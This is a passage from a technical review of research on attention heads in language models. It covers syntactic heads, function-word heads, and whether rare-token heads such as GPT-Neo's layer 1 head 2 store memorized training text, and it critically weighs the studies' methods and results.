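The competing strategy seems to rely on distant words. When Chen and colleagues hid a word and varied how much text surrounded it, the suppressed models improved first with the longest contexts and later with shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on distance. This resembles the behaviour of the heads in GPT-2's first layer that collect a list of recent words regardless of order, and some of those heads favour keywords. But Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the suppressed models attended more to rare tokens.

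*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes a loosely similar competition in a model trained on code-like tasks, though it uses "syntax" to mean fixed symbols rather than links between words. The model first attended mainly to markers such as "LET" and "=", and its accuracy rose quickly once it attended more to the variables in the calculation.

### What suppression leaves open

Chen and colleagues changed syntactic attention and observed the effect on grammar, which is stronger evidence than a match between attention and parse trees. But many grammatical partners in English are neighbours, such as "the" and "astrolabe", so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. A useful control would penalise attention to equally close words that have no grammatical link, but the study reports no such experiment.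 The researchers acknowledge that the cause of the effect on grammar could be a pattern closely associated with syntactic attention.

They also compared 25 public BERT models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Models with higher syntactic scores did not do better on BLiMP. This is compatible with the suppression results if BERT needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and every ordinary model has enough. In the models with promoted attention, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the syntactic score had levelled off, which supports this explanation without proving it.

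### The same change in left-to-right models

A masked model such as BERT might develop differently from a model that generates text from left to right, so Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the measure to left-to-right models in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They trained one- and two-layer GPT-2 models on one billion tokens from CC100, a web corpus, and used public checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters.

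Syntactic attention again appeared abruptly. In the two-layer GPT-2 model, the score rose between 16 million and 64 million training tokens, and in Pythia it rose at around 512 million. Pythia's BLiMP accuracy rose sharply immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in GPT-2, where accuracy was already rising at 4 million tokens. Accuracy stopped rising around the time the score jumped, then began rising again at around 64 million tokens. The early rise shows that a model can learn some of BLiMP before it has strong syntactic heads.

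The timing also depended on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that the timing of induction heads does not depend on model size, and leaves open whether the same is true of syntactic attention. (An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.)

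When Aoyama and Wilcox penalised syntactic attention in two-layer models, the syntactic score stayed low or fell to almost zero. After the point where the jump would have happened, the model with the stronger penalty had the lowest BLiMP accuracy and the unpenalised model had the highest. This supports the result for BERT, though only in very small models.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly asked why language models become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word as training continues. In three of four reading corpora, the fit to human reading times peaked at about the time the specialized heads appeared. Models with the syntactic penalty generally fitted reading times better by the end of training. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the penalty may also have limited later memorization, which could otherwise make rare words more predictable to the models than to people. They did not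 measure memorization, and the "memorization phase" they cite is the rise in complexity that Chen and colleagues observed. Switching off heads one at a time gave mixed results, and no relationship remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Heads that attend to function words

Xiulin Yang, Heidi Getz and Ethan Wilcox changed the training text instead of the loss in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", carry little meaning but indicate sentence structure. In annotated corpora of 186 languages, the researchers found that function words are few but frequent, link to a narrow range of word types, and usually stand at the edge of a phrase.

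They then trained separate GPT-2 small models on about 76 million words of English Wikipedia and on six altered versions of the same text, going through each text ten times. They altered the BLiMP sentences to match and left out 13 of the 67 sets, mostly because the correct answer depended on the function word itself. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Function words in the training text | BLiMP (%) |
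|---|---|
| Unchanged (116 different words) | 72.7 |
| One word for each class, such as determiners | 70.9 |
| Ten invented words in place of each original | 69.7 |
| Moved next to the word they belong with | 69.7 |
| Chosen according to the following word | 67.4 |
| Chosen at random | 67.0 |
| Removed | 60.7 |

Breaking the connection between function words and sentence structure did the most damage, apart from removing the words altogether. The small drop with one word per class was marginally significant.

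To find heads that attend to function words, Yang and colleagues calculated how often each head's strongest link from a word was to a function word, and recorded the top head for each BLiMP set. In the model trained on unchanged English, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, ranked first for most sets. The top heads were spread more widely in most of the models trained on altered versions. The paper describes the concentration as stable across runs, but one of the three runs on unchanged English had a much wider spread than the other two.

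Unlike rare-word heads, these heads favour some of the most common tokens in English. They also differ from Clark and colleagues' syntactic heads, because the score counts any function word, whether or not it is the attending word's grammatical partner. They do not contradict Tian and colleagues' proof that attention moves away from common tokens, because the frequency of real function words varies with context. For example, "the" is much more likely before a noun than before a verb.

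In their ablations, Yang and colleagues left the heads intact and either blocked all attention to and from function words in the test sentences or deleted those words. Deletion lowered accuracy significantly in every model tested, most of all in the one trained on unchanged English. Blocking attention usually lowered accuracy less, and its effects varied more between runs. The models therefore used function words, including their positions, but the experiment doesn't show that they depended on the heads in layers 3 and 4. Deletion also produces sentences unlike anything in the training text, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

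### Could these heads store particular sentences?

Most of the test sentences were probably unseen. Chen and colleagues scored attention on the same newspaper corpus as Clark and colleagues, and neither group reports checking for overlap with the training data. BLiMP's sentences are artificial, and Yang and colleagues describe them as distinct from their training data, but other studies do not report checking. Aoyama and Wilcox do not name the text behind their syntactic score, so that score can't count as evidence about unseen text. For induction heads, they used random token sequences to rule out memorization.

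The timing of syntactic attention is better evidence against memorization than the choice of test text. The GPT-2 models in Aoyama and Wilcox's study developed it within the first 64 million tokens of a one-billion-token sample, so they had processed most of the sentences in the sample no more than once, and many not at all. BERT's jump was also early, by step 20,000. At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, it had processed at most 2.6 billion tokens by then, probably less than one pass through its training data. Heads that form this early are unlikely to have formed by storing sentences the model saw repeatedly, apart from widely duplicated ones.

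A sudden rise is also better explained by a general pattern than by stored sentences. Storing a sentence about a curator would help only with that sentence and close copies, so gains from storage should build up gradually. In BERT, attention improved within a short period across a thousand newspaper articles. The suddenness should not be exaggerated, however, because BLiMP averages results over many kinds of grammar. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, found that learning curves for individual phenomena vary in shape in small Llama models and Pythia.

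General changes in word predictions during training don't require attention heads either. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of left-to-right language models. The models' predictions changed in very similar ways whether they were trained on OpenWebText or the Pile, and so did those of Mamba, an architecture without attention. The study examined predictions in general rather than grammar. Still, changes shared by models with different training data can't come from sentences that only one of them saw.

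Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) compare seen and unseen phrases most directly, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of C4. They split BLiMP pairs by whether the phrase that decides the answer, such as "this sketch" or the incorrect "this sketches", had appeared word for word in those tokens. BLiMP came out after C4 was collected, so its full sentences were not in the training data.

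For five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases they had seen than on phrases they hadn't. The researchers had chosen phenomena where such a delay was measurable, and a sixth that met their initial criteria showed none. Random splits of the same size usually produced shorter delays. But the words in phrases that occur in a corpus are probably more common than the words in phrases that don't, and random splits don't control for that. Some of the early advantage could therefore come from familiarity with the words rather than with the exact phrase.

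As accuracy on unseen phrases improved, a few heads began to attend much more to the word that determines the correct form. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, one head's average attention weight from the noun to the determiner rose by 0.81. This suggests the models were learning to use grammatical context rather than relying only on phrases they had seen. However, Muckatira and colleagues averaged the weights over seen and unseen phrases together, so it is unknown whether the heads treated the two differently.

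## March 2024: A rare-token head proposed as a place of memorization

In translation models and GPT-2, attention to rare tokens looks like part of ordinary prediction. The main argument for linking it to recall comes from *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, a study of GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues compared how this model processes training text that it can and can't recite. Several of their methods identified head 2 in layer 1, which attends mostly to rare tokens, and they called it a "memorization head". But they measured this attention pattern on a sample in which the model could recite only about 3% of the passages. The head therefore attends mostly to rare tokens in text generally, so the pattern doesn't show that the model is reciting.

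### Sorting training text by what the model recites

Stoehr and colleagues took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens, which they call paragraphs, from the Pile, the model's training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first mistake. The memorized group contains the 442 paragraphs for which it reproduced all 50, and the non-memorized group contains the 12,422 for which it reproduced ten or fewer. The other 586 belong to neither group.

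Both groups come from the training data, and the paper states that it does not compare text from that data with text outside it. Its results can't directly show how the head treats unseen text.

The memorized paragraphs printed in the paper are all boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up notices, a list of baseball trademarks and the code of web pages. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) counted 54% of the study's samples as code. Boilerplate often has many copies and is easy to predict. A difference between the memorized and non-memorized paragraphs could therefore come from the kind of text, not from recall.

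### Changing one token of the prompt

To find out which parts of a prompt matter for recitation, the researchers replaced each of its 50 tokens in turn with a random one. One memorized paragraph is an invitation to subscribe to a TIME magazine newsletter. Replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, cut the number of matching tokens in the continuation from 50 to 5. Other memorized paragraphs also had a few distinctive tokens with a large effect, some of them early in the prompt. The new continuations were mostly still grammatical and sensible.

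On average, however, replacing a token changed the model's continuation less for memorized paragraphs than for non-memorized ones, in a comparison of 50 paragraphs from each group. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorized text is more firmly fixed in the model, while other text can easily change to an equally likely paraphrase.

Confidence alone could produce this difference. If a changed prompt lowers the probability of the next token from 0.95 to 0.60, greedy decoding still chooses that token. If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.25, another token may become more likely. The model is more confident about memorized paragraphs, so a fair test would compare them with non-memorized text that it predicts equally confidently. The study does not make this comparison.

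### Gradients that point to one head

To find the weights involved, the researchers next calculated each weight's gradient, which measures how much the loss on the last 50 tokens would change if the weight changed slightly. They then took the largest absolute gradient in each part of the model.

Gradients were larger overall for non-memorized paragraphs, as expected for text the model predicts badly. Gradients for memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers. Partly memorized paragraphs showed a smooth transition between the two patterns.

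They also used an objective that combines forgetting with preserving the rest of the model's behaviour:

$$C = -L(\text{memorized}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{non-memorized})$$

Here *L* is the prediction loss on a memorized paragraph. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on non-memorized paragraphs have moved from the original ones. Lowering *C* therefore makes the memorized text less likely while discouraging other changes.

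The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most with both the ordinary loss and this objective. The paper counts layers from zero, so this head is in the second layer, whereas the rare-word head in translation models is in the first. The vectors that head 2 reads may already contain information that first-layer heads collected from other tokens.

A large gradient shows that changing a weight would affect recitation, but it doesn't show that the weight stores the text. Similarly, changing one character in a web address can bring up a different page, although the address doesn't contain either page.

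### Changing 0.1% of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues then tested whether the gradients had identified useful weights. They trained the model for ten steps to lower *C*, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. The model lost more of the memorized text than when they trained all the weights, and its other continuations changed less. Training a random 0.1% did not have the desired effect.

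The result shows that changing a small part of the network is enough to disrupt recitation. But the test is partly circular, because the researchers chose the weights that most affected *C* and then adjusted them to lower *C*. It also can't show the effect of head 2 alone, since the chosen weights could come from any layer. Overwriting memorized paragraphs with alternative continuations was harder than making the model forget them.

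The study doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to switch off head 2 alone and measure both recitation and general prediction. It does include interchange interventions between the original and altered prompts, and according to the paper, these point to other components.

### What the correlation of −0.97 measures

To measure the head's preference for rare tokens, the researchers counted how often each token occurred in their corpus, which seems to be the sample of paragraphs (about 1.3 million tokens) rather than the whole Pile. They ranked the tokens within each 50-token prompt from rarest to most common. They then recorded how much attention each head gave to the token at each rank from the position of the first generated token, and summed this over all paragraphs. For head 2 in layer 1, the correlation between attention and token frequency was −0.97.

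The correlation of −0.97 seems to describe these totals, not individual tokens, and adding up thousands of paragraphs removes most of the variation between tokens. Suppose a head's average weight falls steadily from 0.03 on the rarest token to 0.01 on the most common, while individual weights typically differ from the average by 0.03. The correlation would be about −0.19 across individual tokens but almost −1 across the totals for 13,450 paragraphs. The −0.97 therefore shows a very regular tendency to give rarer tokens more weight, but not that the head always gives the rarest token the most.

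Tied ranks may also strengthen the correlation. Tokens with equal counts shared a rank, so the last ranks, meant for the most common tokens, often received no attention. This affects every head, however, so it doesn't explain why head 2 had the strongest correlation.

For the question of recall, it matters more that the measurement covers all 13,450 paragraphs in the corpus, of which only 442 (3.3%) were memorized. Suppose the head gave the rarest token an average weight of 0.02 in memorized paragraphs, an even share among 50 tokens, and 0.20 in all others. The overall average would still be 0.194, and the correlation would barely reveal this large difference.

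The head must therefore attend strongly to rare tokens even in text the model can't recite. It also attends strongly to words like "Washington" or "Subscribe" when the model gets most of the continuation wrong, so high attention to them is not evidence that the model is reciting a paragraph. The rare-word head in translation encoders behaves the same way.

The correlation can't show whether the head attends to rare tokens more strongly in memorized paragraphs, or whether recitation depends on the head. A head that attends to rare tokens in general can still supply information that the model needs for recall. The head probably attends to rare tokens in unseen text too, because it does so across thousands of paragraphs that the model never learned to reproduce. But this evidence is indirect, since those paragraphs were still in the training data.

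### Looking up a paragraph by its rare words

Stoehr and colleagues suggest how this attention to rare tokens could help with recall. The model might compute a signature for each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use it to look up a stored paragraph. In this account, head 2 collects distinctive tokens from the prompt and passes information about them to later layers, which match that information to text from training.

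A few rare words can identify a passage precisely. If three words each occurred independently in one passage in 10,000, all three would appear together in only one passage in a trillion. But real words are not independent. "Astrolabe" and "rete" often occur together because they belong to the same subject, which makes them useful clues to the topic of a passage the model has never seen.

The same attention to rare tokens could therefore support both recall and general prediction. GPT-2 small uses its list of recent words to detect the kind of text. If GPT-Neo works similarly, whether it recites a paragraph or writes a plausible new one would depend on how later layers use the list, not on which tokens the head attends to.

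If the idea is right, replacing rare tokens should disrupt recitation more than replacing common tokens equally far from the end of the prompt. Changing the order of the rare words should matter little, since a bag has no order. Switching off the head should harm recitation more than it harms the prediction of equally predictable text. On the first point, the study reports only that the tokens head 2 attends to most are often the ones whose replacement has the largest effect. It doesn't report tests of the other two, and it presents the idea as a hypothesis.

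### Connections that control recitation in the same model

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections between components that control recitation in GPT-Neo 125M. They started with 4,047 passages from the Pile's Wikipedia section that the model completed exactly, and shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the original text. They then compared prompts on either side of that point. For example, after "is a Pakistani field" in one biography, the model predicts "hockey", the next word in the training text. The model's own continuation was "is a Pakistani politician", after which it predicts "who".

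They used gradients to estimate the effect of interchange interventions and found that 141 of about 32,500 connections strongly affected whether the model started reciting. When they replaced the information in these connections with that from prompts that had diverged from the training text, accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 13%. Recitation in this model therefore seems to depend on a network of connections, although they didn't test head 2 in layer 1 by itself. Some of these connections probably also contribute to ordinary prediction, because "hockey" is a likely continuation of "a Pakistani field" even for a model that has never seen the biography.

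Lasy and colleagues found it easier to stop recitation than to start it, and they say this contradicts Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorized text is harder to disturb. The two findings can both be true, because Stoehr and colleagues compared recited text with other text rather than stopping with starting. Lasy and colleagues also chose prompts at the point where one token decides whether recitation continues, so recitation from these prompts was already easy to disrupt.

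Their checks also showed a risk of using ablation. When they replaced the information in the smallest set of connections with zeros or averages instead of information from another prompt, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.15%. They explain that such replacements often produce internal states unlike those the model normally encounters. A model in such a state stops reciting, but it may also lose many of its other abilities.

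### Memorized sequences during the training of Pythia

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied recitation throughout training and removed single attention heads. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, concentrating on the 1-billion-parameter model. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly from the preceding 32. They excluded code and repetitive text, and chose 32 sequences for each of four groups.

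| Group | Sequences | Exact copies in training data | Classed as extractable | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 32 | more than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Recollected | 32 | 5 at most | yes | about 0.25 |
| Duplicated control | 32 | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 |
| Control | 32 | 5 at most | no | about 0.18 |

The last column shows how well training on a sequence improves the prediction of that same sequence. The researchers split each change in loss into contributions from the individual sequences in a training batch. The effect of training on sequence *z* on the loss for sequence *x* is

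$$I_z(x) = -\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u_z \rVert \, \cos(\Phi(x), u_z)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged over the update, and $u_z$ is the part of the update that comes from *z*. The cosine between them, or alignment, is 1 if they point in the same direction. If it is positive, training on *z* improves the prediction of *x*.

A sequence's alignment with its own update would be close to 1 under plain gradient descent with small steps. But Pythia was trained with a version of Adam, which divides each part of the gradient by its recent size. If a model has two weights, with gradients of 3 and 1 and recent sizes of 6 and 0.5, the update is proportional to 0.5 and 2, and its alignment with the gradient is only 0.54.

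For recited sequences, self-alignment was about twice as high as for the controls. But updates from other training data tended to make the model worse at predicting them, so these sequences may have needed repetition to stay memorized. Recollected sequences had almost no such interference. These figures come from simulated updates at saved checkpoints, without the momentum Adam carries over from earlier steps, so they are estimates of the effect of training on the text again.

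Early in training, by step 10,000 of 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, first levelled off at around the same step. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of the memorization happens while the model is learning basic grammar, or even before.

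This conclusion is doubtful for recollected sequences. Their loss fell below that of the controls by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If their copies, at most five each, were spread evenly through the data, the model would have seen fewer than one in ten of these sequences by then. Most of the early advantage must have come from something else, such as near-copies or inherently easier text. Recited sequences can have far more copies, so early memorization is more plausible for them.

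### Removing one head from Pythia

Training on one recited sequence also tended to improve the prediction of others. For roughly the first 20,000 steps, this effect came largely from attention in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues therefore set the parameters of individual heads to zero in the three attention layers with the strongest alignment. For most heads, this had little effect on the memorized sequences, but removing head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected sequence extractable.

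The description of the data gives 32 sequences per group, so "the 64 recited and recollected sequences" in the appendix means both groups combined, and the results are 5 out of 32 and 1 out of 32. Before any intervention, 10% to 20% of the sampled sequences failed the researchers' own check for extractability. Removing the head thus reduced the total number of extractable sequences from somewhere between 51 and 58 to 6.

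Removing the head also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it was multiplied by

$$e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$$

A perplexity of 10, for example, would rise to 12.8. The head therefore helps predict text that the model doesn't recite, although Eichin and colleagues reasonably say that large parts of the model remain intact.

Exact reproduction is also very sensitive to damage. Suppose removing a head makes the model miss 7% of the tokens in memorized text, independently of one another. The chance of getting 32 tokens in a row right is then 0.93³², or about 10%, close to the share of sequences that survived. A moderate loss of general ability could therefore stop most recitation even if the head has no special role in memory. One could test this by removing other components until the loss on control text rises by 0.25 and checking whether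 recitation falls as much.

Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned weights from across the network, although Eichin and colleagues, in comparing the two results, describe the earlier study as stopping memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head. The two heads are in different layers of different models, and Eichin and colleagues don't report which tokens head 0 attends to. Nobody seems to have measured its preference for rare tokens, so the effect of removing it is not evidence that a rare-token head stores or retrieves memorized text. In GPT-2, the first-layer heads that favour rarer tokens mainly join pieces of words or find earlier copies of a token. Either function would help with both recitation and ordinary prediction.

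### Larger models

The same search found no single head with this effect in Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have several versions of the mechanism. They tested only heads in three layers of each model, so they may have missed an important head in another layer.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, by Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), provides some support for this explanation. They replaced one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and ranked the heads by their effect on memorized text in each domain, such as code or law. The share of heads in the top fifth for every domain was 1.56% in Pythia 1B, 0.10% in Pythia 2.8B and zero in Pythia 12B, the largest model. But a head that matters for memorized text in every domain may matter for all text, and the ranking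 doesn't compare memorized passages with non-memorized ones. The printed formula also gives higher scores to heads that change the output less. This contradicts the paper's description and is probably a misprint.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 396 of Pythia 2.8B's 1,024 heads at once, choosing heads the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of memorized sequences it reproduced fell from 20,000 to 2,875, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32. Removing 396 random heads reduced the number of sequences to 4,326 but raised perplexity to 18.30. When they instead chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed 249 heads, and the model still reproduced 6,995 sequences.

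The sets of heads differed, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that many heads contribute to recitation. That is likely, but sets this large could still share a few important heads. The improvement on Wikipedia text is also less surprising because they chose the heads using another part of the same corpus. Adapting the model to Wikipedia in this way may have made it worse at other kinds of text, including those it used to recite.

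The researchers directly compared attention on memorized and non-memorized text. Before the removal, attention weights above 0.95 were 1.4 times as common on memorized sequences in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.76 times as common in GPT-2 XL. But they did not match the sequences for predictability, and they don't report whether the strongly weighted tokens were rare.

### One head with three functions

A head may also do more than the task under study shows. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from Anthropic for examining heads on a wide range of text. They warn that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general.

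One example from Luger and colleagues is a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that it helps the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, Luger and colleagues found two other functions that a study of line breaks alone would have missed. The head connects the two parts of a year, since the model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and it connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability".

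The name "memorization head" came from a similarly narrow comparison, between recited training text and other training text. In the broader measurement from the same paper, the head's attention pattern extended well beyond recitation. That measurement covers attention from only one position, just after a 50-token prompt, so head 2 may behave differently elsewhere in a text.

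## July 2024: Comparing models that did and did not see a sequence

In July 2024, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in whether their training data included certain passages. This let them see what a model would have written if it had never seen a passage, which comparing recited and non-recited passages within one model can't show. They found that a model recites a passage largely with abilities it shares with a model that never saw it. Recited tokens often depended on a grammatical partner or on relatively rare tokens in the prompt. The researchers found this by replacing internal states, not by reading attention weights.

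### A control model and a treatment model

Both models in each pair started from the same Pythia checkpoint. The control model continued training on the part of the Pile that came next in Pythia's training. The treatment model continued on the same data, except that the chosen passages replaced a few examples at regular intervals. These passages made up less than 0.04% of the data. Since everything else was the same, a clear difference between the two models should come from the passages.

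Pythia's optimizer relies on running averages from earlier steps, so resuming from a checkpoint with empty averages would give the first few batches too much influence. In most experiments, the researchers therefore first trained on a million examples to build up these averages. They also trained on a smaller scale than Pythia's developers, with examples of 256 tokens instead of 2,048 and batches of 128 or 40 examples instead of 1,024.

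The study used 100 passages of 256 tokens each, all from documents published after 2020, when the Pile's data end. They came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and code in new programming languages such as Mojo and Gleam. The researchers checked for overlap with the Pile using a filter that sometimes reports false matches but never misses a 50-character match, then searched the Pile itself to rule out the false matches. For the control models, these passages are therefore among the best-documented unseen text in this research.

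The researchers also made a shuffled version of every passage. It has the same rare and common tokens, but their random order leaves little or no predictable structure.

To measure memorization, the researchers prompted a model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage and had it generate 64 more by greedy decoding. The memorized length is the longest exact match with the passage at the start of any of these continuations. They left out prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, because the model could copy them. This is a generous measure because it takes the best result from several hundred prompts.

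### How often the passages appeared

To choose a realistic frequency, Huang and colleagues estimated how often memorized text occurs in the Pile. They took 2,500 sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized and 2,500 that it had not, and counted how often a 16-token piece of each appeared in about 10 million training examples. The median memorized sequence occurred about once in 25,000 examples for the 160-million-parameter model, once in 100,000 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and once in 110,000 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

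They chose two frequencies, one in 50,000 and one in 10,000. The smallest model would often fail to memorize a passage at the first frequency but would usually succeed at the second. At one in 50,000, a passage appears 40 times in two million examples.

The paper gives a different frequency, one in 10 million, for its experiment on which tokens a recited token depends on. This can't be right, because the data for these training runs contained only about two million examples, so most passages would never have appeared. The paper also says the models are the ones from its earlier experiments, which used the two higher frequencies, so "10M" is probably a misprint for "10K".

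### What remains after one exposure

Some of the text that Pythia 6.9B reproduced was very rare in its training data. About 6% of the memorized sequences in the sample occurred less than once in 5 million examples, which could mean that the model had memorized them from one or two exposures. When the researchers read these sequences, they found other explanations:

- 54% were templates in which the prompt usually supplied the variable part.
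- 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17% were ordered number sequences or repetitions.
- 8% combined frequent patterns in a way that the prompt determined, such as the list of medical abbreviations that Pythia could complete before training reached it.

The researchers then tested single exposures directly by putting a passage into the first batch of a 200-step training run and measuring the memorized length every ten steps. They used 16 passages and their shuffled versions. The length peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer carries part of each update into later steps. With 128 examples in a batch, Pythia 6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage at the peak. The peak for shuffled passages was about 5 tokens, regardless of batch size or model size.

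Twelve tokens is far below the 32 or 50 that studies usually require to count a passage as memorized. A single exposure in Pythia's real training would probably leave even less, because the memorized length fell as batches grew and the real batches were eight times as large. The researchers also used about twice the real learning rate. Some of the 12 tokens may be lucky guesses, since the score is the best of several hundred attempts and even a model that has never seen a passage will guess a few of its tokens correctly.

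### Ordinary passages and shuffled ones

Better models memorized more from repeated exposure. Huang and colleagues started from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and the later ones memorized longer stretches of text. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more from 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did from 40.

The shuffled passages tested whether a model finds a stored passage by a unique identifier, such as an unusual combination of tokens. If so, shuffled text should be easy to memorize, because it is full of combinations that occur nowhere else. On average, the models memorized ordinary passages better than shuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model that started from step 10,000. The gap was smaller when the passages appeared more often.

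This counts against the simplest form of the GPT-Neo study's suggestion that a model looks up a paragraph by its rare words. A shuffled passage has the same rare words as the original, so a lookup that ignores order should work equally well for both. But recall also requires producing the continuation, which is harder for shuffled text because each token gives little information about the next. The lookup could therefore succeed even if the model recites less of the shuffled passage. Shuffling the prompt but not the continuation would separate the two steps, but the paper reports no such test.

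In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found what looks like the opposite result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments in the same run. In one, they planted canaries, artificial strings added to training data to test for memorization. Canaries made of rare tokens were easier to memorize than those made of random tokens or tokens chosen with a model. Raising the number of copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 doubled its measured privacy risk.

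The two studies measure different things, however. Privacy risk here means how easily one can tell from a model that a string was in its training data, not whether the model can recite the string. Suppose training raises a rare token's probability from one in a million to 1%. That 10,000-fold increase is easy to detect, but greedy decoding will probably choose something else. If training instead raises an ordinary token's probability from 20% to 60%, the probability only triples, but greedy decoding will now choose that token. Huang and colleagues observed a similar difference during training, when perplexity fell faster on the memorized shuffled passages than on the ordinary ones.

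### Which prompt tokens a recited token depends on

To find out what triggers recitation, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions on treatment models. They prompted a model with the opening of a memorized passage, then replaced its internal state at one token and one layer with the state from the same token position and layer when the model processed a random text from the Pile. If this changed the next recited token, that token depended on the replaced state.

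Let $p_l$ be the share of trials in which the model still produces the memorized token after a replacement at place *l*. The dependency score for recited token *t* is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

Suppose the token survives 98% of replacements at one place, 90% at another and 5% at a third. The score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the token depends strongly on something in the prompt. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which would give 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. This is almost certainly an error, because the researchers state that the first recited token must score 1. Replacing the final layer's state at the end of the prompt replaces the prediction itself, so $p_l$ there is close to zero, and only "min" gives a score close to 1.

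The researchers applied this test to 50 passages, both ordinary and shuffled, in the 160-million-parameter model. Many recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, and the share that depended on it fell as the recitation went on. The researchers also checked that Pythia 6.9B behaved similarly on 50 memorized sequences from the Pile.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which ends with "thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" in the prompt, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". Any model of English could predict "much" there, so the model may need to memorize only some of the tokens and can fill in the rest.

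A low score doesn't always mean that the model produced a token through general prediction. Earlier recited tokens can pass on recalled information, so a later token may no longer depend on the prompt. The researchers also replaced only one state at a time, so if two places in the prompt hold the same information, replacing either one may change nothing.

### Grammatical partners and rare tokens

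The dependencies often resembled grammatical ones. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. Where a passage had no clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prompt's tokens, and those tokens were relatively rare.

The paper supports this with examples and gives no counts. It doesn't specify a corpus or cut-off for "rare", or compare the result with how often a dependency would fall on a rare token or a grammatical partner by chance. It also doesn't report testing the same dependencies in the control models, which would show whether a verb influences its object just as much when the model has never seen the sentence.

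These dependencies also differ from attention weights. Information can move between positions only through attention, but it may pass through other positions on the way, or through a head that gives the prompt token only a small weight. Replacing the state at "restored" could therefore change the prediction of "astrolabe" even if no head that makes the prediction attends mainly to "restored".

Pythia also has to predict the object before it appears, whereas BERT's head for direct objects links an object to its verb when both are already in the text. So if a recited object depends on its verb, that is not evidence that Pythia used a head of this kind.

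### Recitation without the exact words

Most recited tokens depended on states in the middle layers, where a model usually represents more than the identity of a single token. Huang and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of a prompt matters by changing the Harry Potter opening and giving it to Pythia 6.9B. The model still recited the original ending when they replaced the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" and changed the house number to twenty-one, but not when they kept the Dursleys and changed "proud to say" to "glad to say".

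In these examples, the rare name was neither necessary nor sufficient for recitation. But "Slytherin" is also a rare word from the same novels, so the model may respond to the subject a rare word suggests rather than to the word itself. The researchers report that similar substitutes were more likely to work than random ones, but give no rates.

### Moving internal states from one model to the other

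The control models allow a more direct test. A control model never learned the injected passage and can't recite it by itself, but it can process internal states from a treatment model that memorized the passage. If the control model then produces the passage's next token, its layers must be able to use those states.

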